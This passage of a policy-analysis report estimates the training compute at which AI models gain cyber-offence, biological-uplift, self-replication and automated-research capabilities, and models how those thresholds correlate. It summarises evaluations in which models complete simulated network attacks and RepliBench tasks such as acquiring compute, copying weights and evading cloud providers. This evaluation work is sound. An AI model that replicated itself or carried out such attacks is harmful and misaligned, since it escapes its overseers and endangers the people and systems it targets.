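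These results don't give a figure for onset compute, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models. Astra, which met OpenAI's Critical level in September 2026, is also closed. Its result gives a more relevant bound, because the Critical level concerns hardened systems and is much stricter than AISI's ranges, but an analyst can't express that bound in FLOP without knowing Astra's training compute.

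Open-weight models can fill the gap if they trail closed models closely enough. AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

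Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks from five fields, whereas results on AISI's narrow cyber tasks put it five months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

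With a lag of this size, an analyst can usually get a numerical bound within a year. For example, if a closed model of unknown size passes a test in January and an open-weight model passes it in July, the open-weight model's compute is an upper bound on the onset compute with July's methods.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Evidence soon came from two models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The results on "The Last Ones" come from AISI and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

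| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, yet it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. That success meets the threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues. It is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 meets a definition requiring success in 10% of attempts, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. On a separate test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average.

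Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They report that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular ran the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, just over five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so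 for this skill, at least, the lag stayed within AISI's range.

If Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5, which the name suggests but does not prove, pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if later training doubled that, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A reasonable provisional bound for attacks on weakly defended systems is therefore 10^25 FLOP. The error is perhaps a factor of two if the assumption about the base is right, and possibly much more if it is wrong. Estimating the compute for Kimi K3 would require the same details about its size and training data. Its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but K3 could have taken many times as much.

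This bound is ten times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after a little over two years a developer could reach the same capability without exceeding that ceiling.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the bound harder to interpret because the weaker model's total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker on exploits than US models. The omitted compute hardly matters for a ceiling adopted today, since the strong models already exist and developers can keep the outputs they have collected. But the bound may be too low for a capability that no existing model has, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

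There are also reasons to think less than 10^25 FLOP would be enough. Training methods matter a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro took more pre-training compute than GLM-5, by the estimates above, but did worse than GLM-5.2 on AISI's tests. Testers could also get better results from small models, as AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance. When it spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one leading model, it raised the success rate on its development tasks by almost 10 percentage points. The better setup needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

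Low prices make poor reliability less of an obstacle for an attacker. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If a model at that lower price succeeded 2% of the time, 70 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of producing at least one success.

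### Autonomous replication

Testers don't want to let a model try to copy itself across the open internet for 30 days, so they split replication into smaller tasks and test models on each one in a controlled environment.

AISI's RepliBench is the main example. Its 20 evaluations include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. The AISI trends report gives results for 11 of them, covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining machines, copying the model onto them, and staying there. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two frontier models by summer 2025.

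An average success rate of 60% per stage is a poor guide to how often a model will complete the whole sequence. Suppose a model has to complete five stages. If it succeeds at each one 60% of the time, it gets through all five in about 8% of attempts. If it succeeds 90% of the time at three stages and 10% of the time at the other two, its average is almost the same, but it gets through all five in less than 1% of attempts.

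Real models look more like the second case. AISI found that they were good at the early stages, obtaining money and machines, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Their average score could therefore rise because they improved at stages that weren't holding them back, so the score at the weakest stage is more informative for estimating onset compute.

The tasks also leave out most of the opposition that a replicating system would meet. A real cloud provider can notice odd behaviour and close an account, and a bank can ask for further proof of identity. The system would have to complete all the steps in order, undetected, and then pay its bills for a month. AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but anyone setting a threshold based on ability has to assume that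 someone might tell a model to replicate.

On the other hand, the tasks may underestimate models that can steal what they need. Several 2026 models can break into weakly defended networks in simulations, and a system with that ability might not have to pass an identity check or rent a machine. Scores from 2025 don't reflect this improvement in hacking.

The compute figures are as imprecise as the tests. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a frontier model available in summer 2025 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. If the two highest-scoring models used no more than that, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is an upper bound on the compute needed to succeed at most of the simplified tasks. This bound is probably far too high, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another 2025 frontier model, used about a fifteenth as much. AISI's finding that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months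 can't be used to lower the bound, because it covers only cyber tasks and AISI warns against extending it to other capabilities. No test gives an upper bound for replication as defined.

### Automated AI research

Much of AI research is programming, which is easy to test. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. AISI calculates from data collected by METR, a non-profit, that the length of software tasks models can complete (their "time horizon") has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI also tests models on simplified AI research.

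But the definition concerns how fast a whole company progresses, which also depends on chips and experiments. The most direct evidence therefore comes from the companies, and it is hard to reconcile.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

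The two statements can both be true, because a steady trend does not show what would have happened without AI. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, so that without AI the lab's progress would have slowed to two-thirds of its former rate (an invented figure). If AI restores the old rate, the index shows no acceleration, but the lab is progressing one and a half times as fast as it would without AI, which Kavukcuoglu could fairly call a major factor.

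Whether a threshold has been crossed depends on how it is defined. Google's threshold refers to progress well beyond historical rates, so a steady index is evidence that it has not been crossed. The definition used here compares progress with and without AI, which the lab's index does not measure. A company could measure this by giving AI tools to some teams and withholding them from others, but competing companies have little reason to slow down some of their staff.

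The lab's chief also has an interest in describing its products as powerful, while the October report was based on at least some measurements. The report therefore deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated, but neither statement rules out a large contribution from AI.

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment was similarly split. It found that the company met its own threshold but that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not. Only the judgement about the model bears on onset compute, and it amounts to a failed test, with some uncertainty. This failure is more informative than a novice's failure in a laboratory because Anthropic knows its own research process and is well placed to get the most out of its model. But if Claude Mythos 5.2 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, for instance, its failure is little evidence of what a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could do.

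No general-purpose model has clearly passed the tests for this capability, so there is no upper bound on the training compute it needs either. The probability distribution for that compute should extend well above the level used for current models, but should also put a fair amount of probability near that level, because the underlying programming skills have improved so quickly.

### The bounds as of December 2026

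Each numerical bound below is for an easier event than the one in the definition. An analyst can use it to decide where to centre a distribution, but shouldn't cut the distribution off there.

| Capability | Best upper bound on onset compute | Quality of evidence | Main reason the true figure could be lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | None for the event as defined; about 10^25 FLOP for one robot-assisted laboratory task (o4-mini) | Weak: large effects on written plans, but an inconclusive trial of practical work | Trained users may gain more than the novices in most trials |
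| Cyber offence | About 10^25 FLOP for weakly defended simulated networks, if GLM-5.3 shares GLM-5's base; no numerical bound for defended ones | The best of the four: several testers and consistent results, but no active defenders | Better training methods, tools and larger run-time budgets could let smaller models pass |
| Autonomous replication | None for the event as defined; about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for most simplified tasks | Weak: separate tasks, results from 2025 and speculative compute estimates | Models with far less compute may have similar abilities, and hacking could replace the hardest steps |
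| Automated AI research | None | Weak: company statements that use different comparisons | Many copies of a smaller model, with a large run-time budget, might do the same work |

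## How far the four thresholds move together

To find the distribution of the lowest onset compute, an analyst needs a distribution for each of the four and a judgment of how strongly they are correlated, since four thresholds that rise and fall together behave almost like one. Researchers have published many correlations between AI abilities, but most of them don't measure the correlation between these thresholds.

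### Two meanings of correlation

The published figures are usually correlations across models. For example, they measure whether models that do well on a coding test also tend to do well on a biology test. Anyone can measure this by giving both tests to enough models.

The compute at which the first threshold is crossed depends on how strongly the analyst's uncertainties about the onset computes, the training compute at which each capability appears, are correlated. Suppose her distributions for cyber offence and biological uplift are equally wide bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.6. If cyber offence turns out to need ten times less compute than she expected, she should lower her estimate for biological uplift by 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of four.

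Models' scores on two tests can be highly correlated even when the analyst's uncertainties about the two thresholds are not, and the reverse is also possible. Even if every model ranks in exactly the same place on the coding test and the biology test, the analyst may have no idea what score a model needs to take over a defended network or to guide a novice through laboratory work. If she then found that hacking needs a surprisingly low score, she would learn nothing about the score needed for laboratory work. Developers might instead specialise, so that the best coding models are mediocre at biology. If her main doubt is how efficient the best training methods are, a surprise about the compute needed for hacking should still change her estimate for biology.

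### Splitting the uncertainty

We can estimate how far the thresholds move together using a simple model of how compute produces capability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes built in much the same way). A single measure of general capability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The families differed in how much capability they gained from a given amount of compute.

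This suggests the equation

general capability = a + b × log(compute)

where *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the gain from each extra order of magnitude. If capability *i* needs a general level of k_i, solving for compute gives

log(onset compute of *i*) = (k_i − a) / b + d_i

The last term, d_i, accounts for models being better or worse in a domain than their general capability suggests, perhaps because training data is plentiful or scarce. Onset compute is the least anyone could use, so *a* and *b* have to describe the most efficient recipe available on the stated date rather than a typical one.

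Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 150 on a general index and that each order of magnitude of compute adds 10 points. Cyber offence needs a score of 160, so it appears at 10^26 FLOP, and automated AI research needs 170, so it appears at 10^27. If some developer has a recipe that scores 5 points higher at every level of compute, both thresholds are half an order of magnitude lower than these estimates. If instead cyber offence needs a score of only 155, its threshold falls by the same amount but the threshold for AI research doesn't change.

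Errors in *a* and *b* therefore create shared uncertainty, which moves all the onset computes in the same direction, while errors in k_i and d_i create private uncertainty, which affects only one capability. An error in *b* moves some thresholds further than others. If each order of magnitude of compute added only 5 points in the example, the threshold for cyber offence would rise by one order of magnitude and the threshold for AI research by two. The calculation below omits this difference and uses the same shared uncertainty for all four thresholds.

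Let *s* be the standard deviation of the shared error, meaning its typical size in orders of magnitude, and let *p* be the standard deviation of each private error. If the errors are independent of one another, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so each log onset compute has a variance of s² + p². Any two of them have only the shared error in common, which makes their covariance s². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

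correlation = s² / (s² + p²)

With a shared standard deviation of 1.0 and a private one of 0.8, the correlation is 1 / 1.64, or about 0.61. The table gives the correlation for other values.

| Shared standard deviation | Private standard deviation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

*All figures are invented. Standard deviations are in orders of magnitude.*

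The correlation between the thresholds rises if an analyst becomes less sure about all four at once, which raises *s*, and falls if she becomes less sure what each separate event requires.

### How closely the abilities of models are linked

Models that are good at one thing do tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis list these two figures in reverse, but its summary, that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, fits only this order.)

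Factor analysis checks whether a few hidden quantities could account for the scores on many tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied it to 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. If all ten benchmarks depended on that factor equally, any two would have a correlation of 0.75, which is close to Epoch AI's median.

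The share is smaller in a more varied set of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the benchmarks behind Epoch's capability index, keeping only those created since 2023. The largest component, general capability, captured about half the variance. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it separated models that are good at acting as agents and weaker at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models filled the top five places on this component, hence the title.

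These benchmarks mostly measure harmless skills. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity rose strongly with both general capability and training compute. Such knowledge is closer to the abilities a ceiling has to guard against, although using viruses or exploits takes more than knowing facts about them.

Some of the agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models improve by 10 points a year on each of two tests, and that each model also has strengths and weaknesses worth about 10 points that are unrelated between the tests. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over six years, the tests' scores have a correlation of 0.75. If they are spread over one year, the correlation is 0.08. The strengths and weaknesses are the same size in both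 cases, but general improvement accounts for much more of the variation in scores over six years than over one.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date by estimating the score expected for each model's date and correlating only the amounts by which models beat or missed it. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation dropped from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the main factor dropped from 90% to 77%. Most of the link between abilities remained. But this adjustment removes only a straight-line trend, and it doesn't account for differences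 in size between models released on the same day.

Krakauer also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and takes this to suggest that the two skills are nearly independent. The evidence is weak because few models had scores on both, and the best models were already close to full marks on HumanEval by the time MMLU-Pro appeared, which left little variation to correlate. He finds that the main factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but the later figure comes from only four models.

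### What these figures say about thresholds

In the equation for onset compute, a correlation across models is mainly evidence about d_i, the domain-specific term. If models' scores in a domain closely follow their general capability, an analyst can assume that d_i is small. The correlation provides no information about k_i, the level of general capability at which the dangerous event becomes possible.

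In the example, the private standard deviation is 0.8, which is a variance of 0.64. Suppose that 0.16 of this variance comes from d_i and 0.48 from k_i. If new data showed that all models had exactly the same profile of abilities, d_i would disappear. Even with this perfect correlation between models, the correlation between onset computes would rise only from 0.61 to 0.68.

For ordinary benchmarks, researchers can estimate something very like k_i. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method works well only for benchmarks that some models already pass, and they think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still do badly.

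Dangerous capabilities that no model has clearly shown are in the same position, without even a low score on the real event to start from. If analysts tend to overestimate the difficulty of whatever models can't yet do, they will make that mistake about all four thresholds. Part of the uncertainty about k_i would then be shared across the thresholds, making the true correlation higher than the split implies.

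Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. If so, the high correlations mostly show that bigger models are better at nearly everything. That supports using one *a* and one *b* for all four capabilities, but that choice was never the main source of doubt about where the thresholds lie.

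Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor: a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves everything a model does, and a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the contingent explanation is right, the dangerous capabilities need not keep pace with the benchmarks. Few customers pay for a model that can copy itself between servers, so this ability might lag behind until a developer worked on it deliberately. That developer might then reach it with much less compute than the general trend implies. The possibilities of a lag and of a deliberate effort both make d_i more uncertain and lower the correlation.

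The evidence for either explanation is mixed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that a company's priorities have a lasting effect on its models. But Claude's gap in maths may be closing. It was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150.

On an index of cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead is a stronger case for separate abilities only if its general capability did not jump as well. *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, from Developments Today, reports that AISI thought the gain was probably a by-product of broader improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, the surprise came through *a*, and an analyst should have lowered her estimates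 for the other thresholds too.

Surprises that affect several thresholds at once can be large. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its index of general capability, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An analyst who had extrapolated the slower trend would have overestimated the time to every threshold that depends on general capability. However, these gains are measured per year rather than per unit of training compute, so the 14 points include the effect of larger training runs as well as better methods.

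### Evidence from forecasts

Measuring how far the thresholds move together would ideally take many sets of onset computes. But each dangerous capability appears for the first time only once, so there is only one set to observe, and most of the capabilities have not appeared yet.

Forecasts of ordinary benchmarks can partly substitute for evidence about the thresholds themselves, because forecasters can be wrong about several benchmarks at once. If the forecasts are all too low, the error was shared, but if some are too high and others too low, much of the error was specific to individual benchmarks.

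Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 cover coding, cybersecurity and AI research. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used one general measure for all three areas. They predicted how highly users would rate the best chatbots on a given date and converted that rating into a benchmark score. The other set comes from a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work, who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

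| Benchmark | Forecast from the general measure | Median forecast in the survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both methods overestimated performance on software and underestimated it on cybersecurity. They disagreed on AI research, where Pimpale and colleagues had data only for simple test setups and the final result covers five of the benchmark's seven problems. Using a single general measure did not make the errors go in the same direction across benchmarks, which suggests that the uncertainty specific to each benchmark is substantial, even for benchmarks with a clear record.

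These results are much weaker evidence about the size of the shared uncertainty. All the forecasts cover about the same year, so there was only one chance for *a* and *b* to differ from what people expected. That can show how far the domains spread apart, but measuring how far they tend to move as a group would take many years of forecasts.

The survey also contains a rough test of how people revise their beliefs, because OpenAI announced a strong new model, o3, while the survey was still open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher. Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Shared uncertainty would produce both patterns. But different people may have answered before and after the announcement, and some people are more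 optimistic than others about all technology, which could make their forecasts move together even if the thresholds are unrelated.

The same respondents estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings by the end of 2025. Their median probabilities were 60% for a rise to "medium" in cybersecurity, 65% for a rise to "medium" in autonomy, and 30% for a rise to "high" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The chance of all three was about 12% if the events were independent, and 30% if they were as closely linked as those probabilities allow. The outcome was therefore at most 2.6 times as likely under the closest possible link as under independence.

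Even that factor is generous, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system by then and Epoch AI had to judge the biological question from the old wording. OpenAI made all the underlying assessments, so if it became more cautious in general, all three ratings could have risen without any change in the models. Forecasters may also have been wrong about biology. Epoch AI notes that another study found superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predictions) and biology experts badly underestimated how much AI would help.

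Experts have also underestimated AI progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of very hard coding problems in 2026. The institute concluded from newer results that this was far too low. The underestimates in biology, cybersecurity and coding suggest a shared error, although the software forecasts in the table were overestimates.

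All of these forecasts are of dates, so they probably overstate how strongly the compute thresholds are correlated. If investors unexpectedly double their spending on chips, models will reach every benchmark sooner and the date forecasts will all be too late, even though the training compute at which each capability appears has not changed.

A better survey would ask each expert about compute directly. For example, it could ask by how many orders of magnitude they would lower their estimate for biological uplift if cyber offence turned out to need ten times less compute than they thought. It should then ask the same question with the two capabilities swapped. If an expert answers 0.9 to one question and 0.4 to the other, the implied correlation is the square root of the product of the two answers, which is 0.6. The answers can reasonably differ because the expert may be much less certain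 about one threshold than the other.

### When one capability changes the others

Automated AI research would produce better algorithms, which would raise *a* in the equation and lower every onset compute. No correlation describes this link between automated AI research and the other capabilities.

The effect of automated research on the other thresholds runs mainly in one direction. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, does nothing to improve training methods. A correlation can't represent this because it is symmetrical. It also describes beliefs about the thresholds on a fixed date, whereas automated research would change the thresholds themselves on later dates.

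If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the usual rate, a cyber threshold of 10^26 FLOP today would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If automated research doubles the rate of progress, the yearly reduction becomes ninefold, and the threshold would fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period, close to the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The safety margin between the ceiling and the threshold would then almost disappear, even if nobody trained a larger model.

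People disagree about how strong the effect would be. METR (2025) notes that some expect acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt that it would be so dramatic. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. An agreement limiting chips would also limit the experiments that research depends on. Partial automation could speed up research before AI systems meet the full definition, so the threefold and ninefold rates are best read as a range rather than as forecasts for before and after a single event.

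If automated AI research is the last of the four capabilities to appear, the other three thresholds have already been crossed, so it cannot change which was first. If it appears early, an analyst should lower the other three thresholds from that date onwards.

For a ceiling meant to last several years, an analyst can instead treat the future pace of research as extra shared uncertainty. After two years, the effects of the threefold and ninefold rates differ by 0.95 orders of magnitude, which adds a standard deviation of about 0.48 if the two rates are equally likely. With the earlier figures of 1.0 and 0.8, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.66. She should use only one of the two methods, because using both would count the same effect twice.

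Hacking skill could also make autonomous replication easier, which is a reason to give those two thresholds a higher correlation than the other pairs.

### A defensible range

The correlation between the four thresholds should be somewhere between zero and one. It is above zero because nobody knows exactly how efficiently the best recipe turns compute into general capability, as the very different amounts of compute used for Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 illustrate. It is below one because nobody knows exactly how far apart the thresholds are, since three of them don't yet have a firm upper bound.

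Between these extremes, a range of about 0.3 to 0.8 is defensible. It rests on judgement, since no data set measures the quantity directly.

The low end of the correlation range corresponds to a shared standard deviation of 0.6 and a private one of 0.9. It suits a ceiling based on the methods of a single date, because open-weight models with known training compute then reduce the uncertainty about *a* and *b*, while the uncertainty about what each event requires remains wide. Nobody knows how good a model must be to double a novice's success in the laboratory, or to survive for a month on machines whose owners are trying to remove it. The correlation would also be lower if the contingent explanation of general capability were correct, or if developers concentrated on one dangerous skill.

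The high end means a shared standard deviation of 1.2 and a private one of 0.6. It suits a ceiling that has to last for years, because a new training method or faster research could lower every threshold at once in that time. It also requires that the deep explanation is largely right and that analysts share a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of whatever models can't yet do.

The correlation need not be the same for all six pairs of thresholds. Cyber offence, autonomous replication and automated AI research all depend on programming and on carrying out long tasks at a computer. If uncertainty about these common skills accounts for 0.25 of the example's private variance of 0.64 (both in orders of magnitude squared), the correlation between any two of the three rises to 0.76, while their correlation with biological uplift stays at 0.61. Biological uplift is less correlated with the others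 because part of its threshold depends on how well people work with their hands, which training a model with more compute does little to change.

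## Calculating the chance that at least one threshold is crossed

*The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets two conditions for a ceiling on training compute to work. Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and any model that a developer can train below the ceiling must be harmless. The calculation in this section gives the chance that the second condition fails at a given ceiling.

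### The formula and its limits

The first crossing is above some amount of compute *c* only if all four onset computes are above *c*. Therefore

P(first crossing ≤ c) = 1 − P(all four onset computes > c)

This formula is always true, but the four separate distributions aren't enough to calculate its last term, the probability that all four thresholds are high together.

Even with no information about dependence, the answer has limits, which statisticians call the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each capability is reachable at *c*, then

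largest of the four ≤ P(first crossing ≤ c) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

The chance that at least one of the four capabilities is reachable at training compute *c* is at least the chance for the likeliest capability and at most the sum of the four chances (or 100%, if the sum is more than that). The lower limit holds because whenever the likeliest capability is reachable, at least one is. The upper limit holds because the sum counts a case more than once if more than one capability is reachable in it, so the sum can be too high but never too low. The chance equals the sum only if no two capabilities are ever reachable together at *c*.

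In a hypothetical case where each of the four capabilities has a 5% chance of being reachable at *c*, the chance that at least one is reachable is between 5% and 20%. If the four are independent, the chance that none is reachable is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 18.5%.

### A model with one shared surprise

To get a single answer between the limits, an analyst has to describe the dependence. The simplest widely used description comes from banking, where lenders want to know how many loans might fail in the same recession. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives each borrower a score that combines the state of the economy with the borrower's own luck. The same structure fits onset computes, with shared uncertainty in place of the economy and private uncertainty in place of luck:

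X_i = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i

Here X_i is the surprise in the onset compute of capability *i*, measured in standard deviations from its median on the logarithmic scale. Y is the shared surprise and Z_i is the private one. Y and all the Z_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between the surprises of any two capabilities is ρ, which equals s² / (s² + p²) from the previous section. A negative Y means that all four capabilities tend to appear at less compute than expected, for instance because training methods are unusually efficient.

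If Y were known, the four capabilities would be independent, because only their private surprises would remain. The chance that a given capability is reachable at *c* would be

p(Y) = Φ((z − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below x, and z is the point that such a draw falls below with the capability's overall chance. For a 5% chance, z is −1.645. The calculation then has three steps: work out this chance for each scenario of Y, work out the chance of at least one crossing as if the capabilities were independent, and average the results according to how likely each scenario is.

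The table shows this calculation for the level case with a correlation of 0.5, using scenarios one standard deviation apart. Each scenario's weight is the height of the bell curve at that point.

| Shared surprise Y | Weight | Chance for each capability | Chance of at least one | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 24.2% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 39.9% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.57 |
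| −1 | 24.2% | 9.2% | 32.1% | 7.78 |
| −2 | 5.4% | 37.2% | 84.5% | 4.56 |
| −3 | 0.4% | 75.0% | 99.6% | 0.44 |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented figures.*

The contributions add up to 14.4%, and scenarios outside the table add less than 0.02 percentage points. A much finer calculation gives the same figure. As a check, averaging the third column with the same weights returns the 5% that each capability started with.

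Most of the 14.4% comes from scenarios in which methods are one or two standard deviations better than expected. When Y is −2, several capabilities are likely to be reachable at once. These scenarios account for much of each capability's 5% chance, but each counts only once towards the chance that at least one is reachable, so the result is lower than 18.5%.

### Why a higher correlation lowers the answer

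With a correlation of 0.8, the chance in the level case falls to 10.6%, and with perfect correlation it is 5%. The chance falls as correlation rises, as Slepian's inequality implies. David Slepian proved the inequality in *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962).

*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states the inequality for two sets of normal variables with the same means and variances. If every covariance in the first set is at least as large as the matching covariance in the second, the first set is at least as likely to have all its values above a given threshold *c*. When the variables are onset computes, all values being above *c* means that no dangerous capability is reachable with compute *c*. Raising the correlations therefore cannot increase the chance of at least one crossing. The inequality also holds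 when each variable has its own threshold, so the capabilities need not have equal chances.

The correlations don't have to be equal either. In the previous section's example, cyber offence, autonomous replication and automated AI research had correlations of 0.76 with one another and 0.61 with biological uplift. By Slepian's inequality, the chance of crossing at least one threshold must then lie between its values when every correlation is 0.76 and when every correlation is 0.61. In the level case, these are 11.2% and 13.2%. Analysts who disagree about individual correlations can calculate these bounds first to see whether the disagreement matters.

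If the onset computes are jointly normal on the logarithmic scale and no pair is negatively correlated, Slepian's inequality lowers the upper Boole–Fréchet limit to the chance under independence. In the level case, this narrows the range from 5–20% to 5–18.5%. As the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the values defended in the previous section, the chance of crossing at least one threshold falls from about 16% to about 11%.

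The result depends on normality. *Geometric Covering using Random Fields* (Gonçalves, Keren and colleagues, 2023) notes that it fails for some other kinds of random variable. The section on the far tail below includes an example.

### When one capability is ahead

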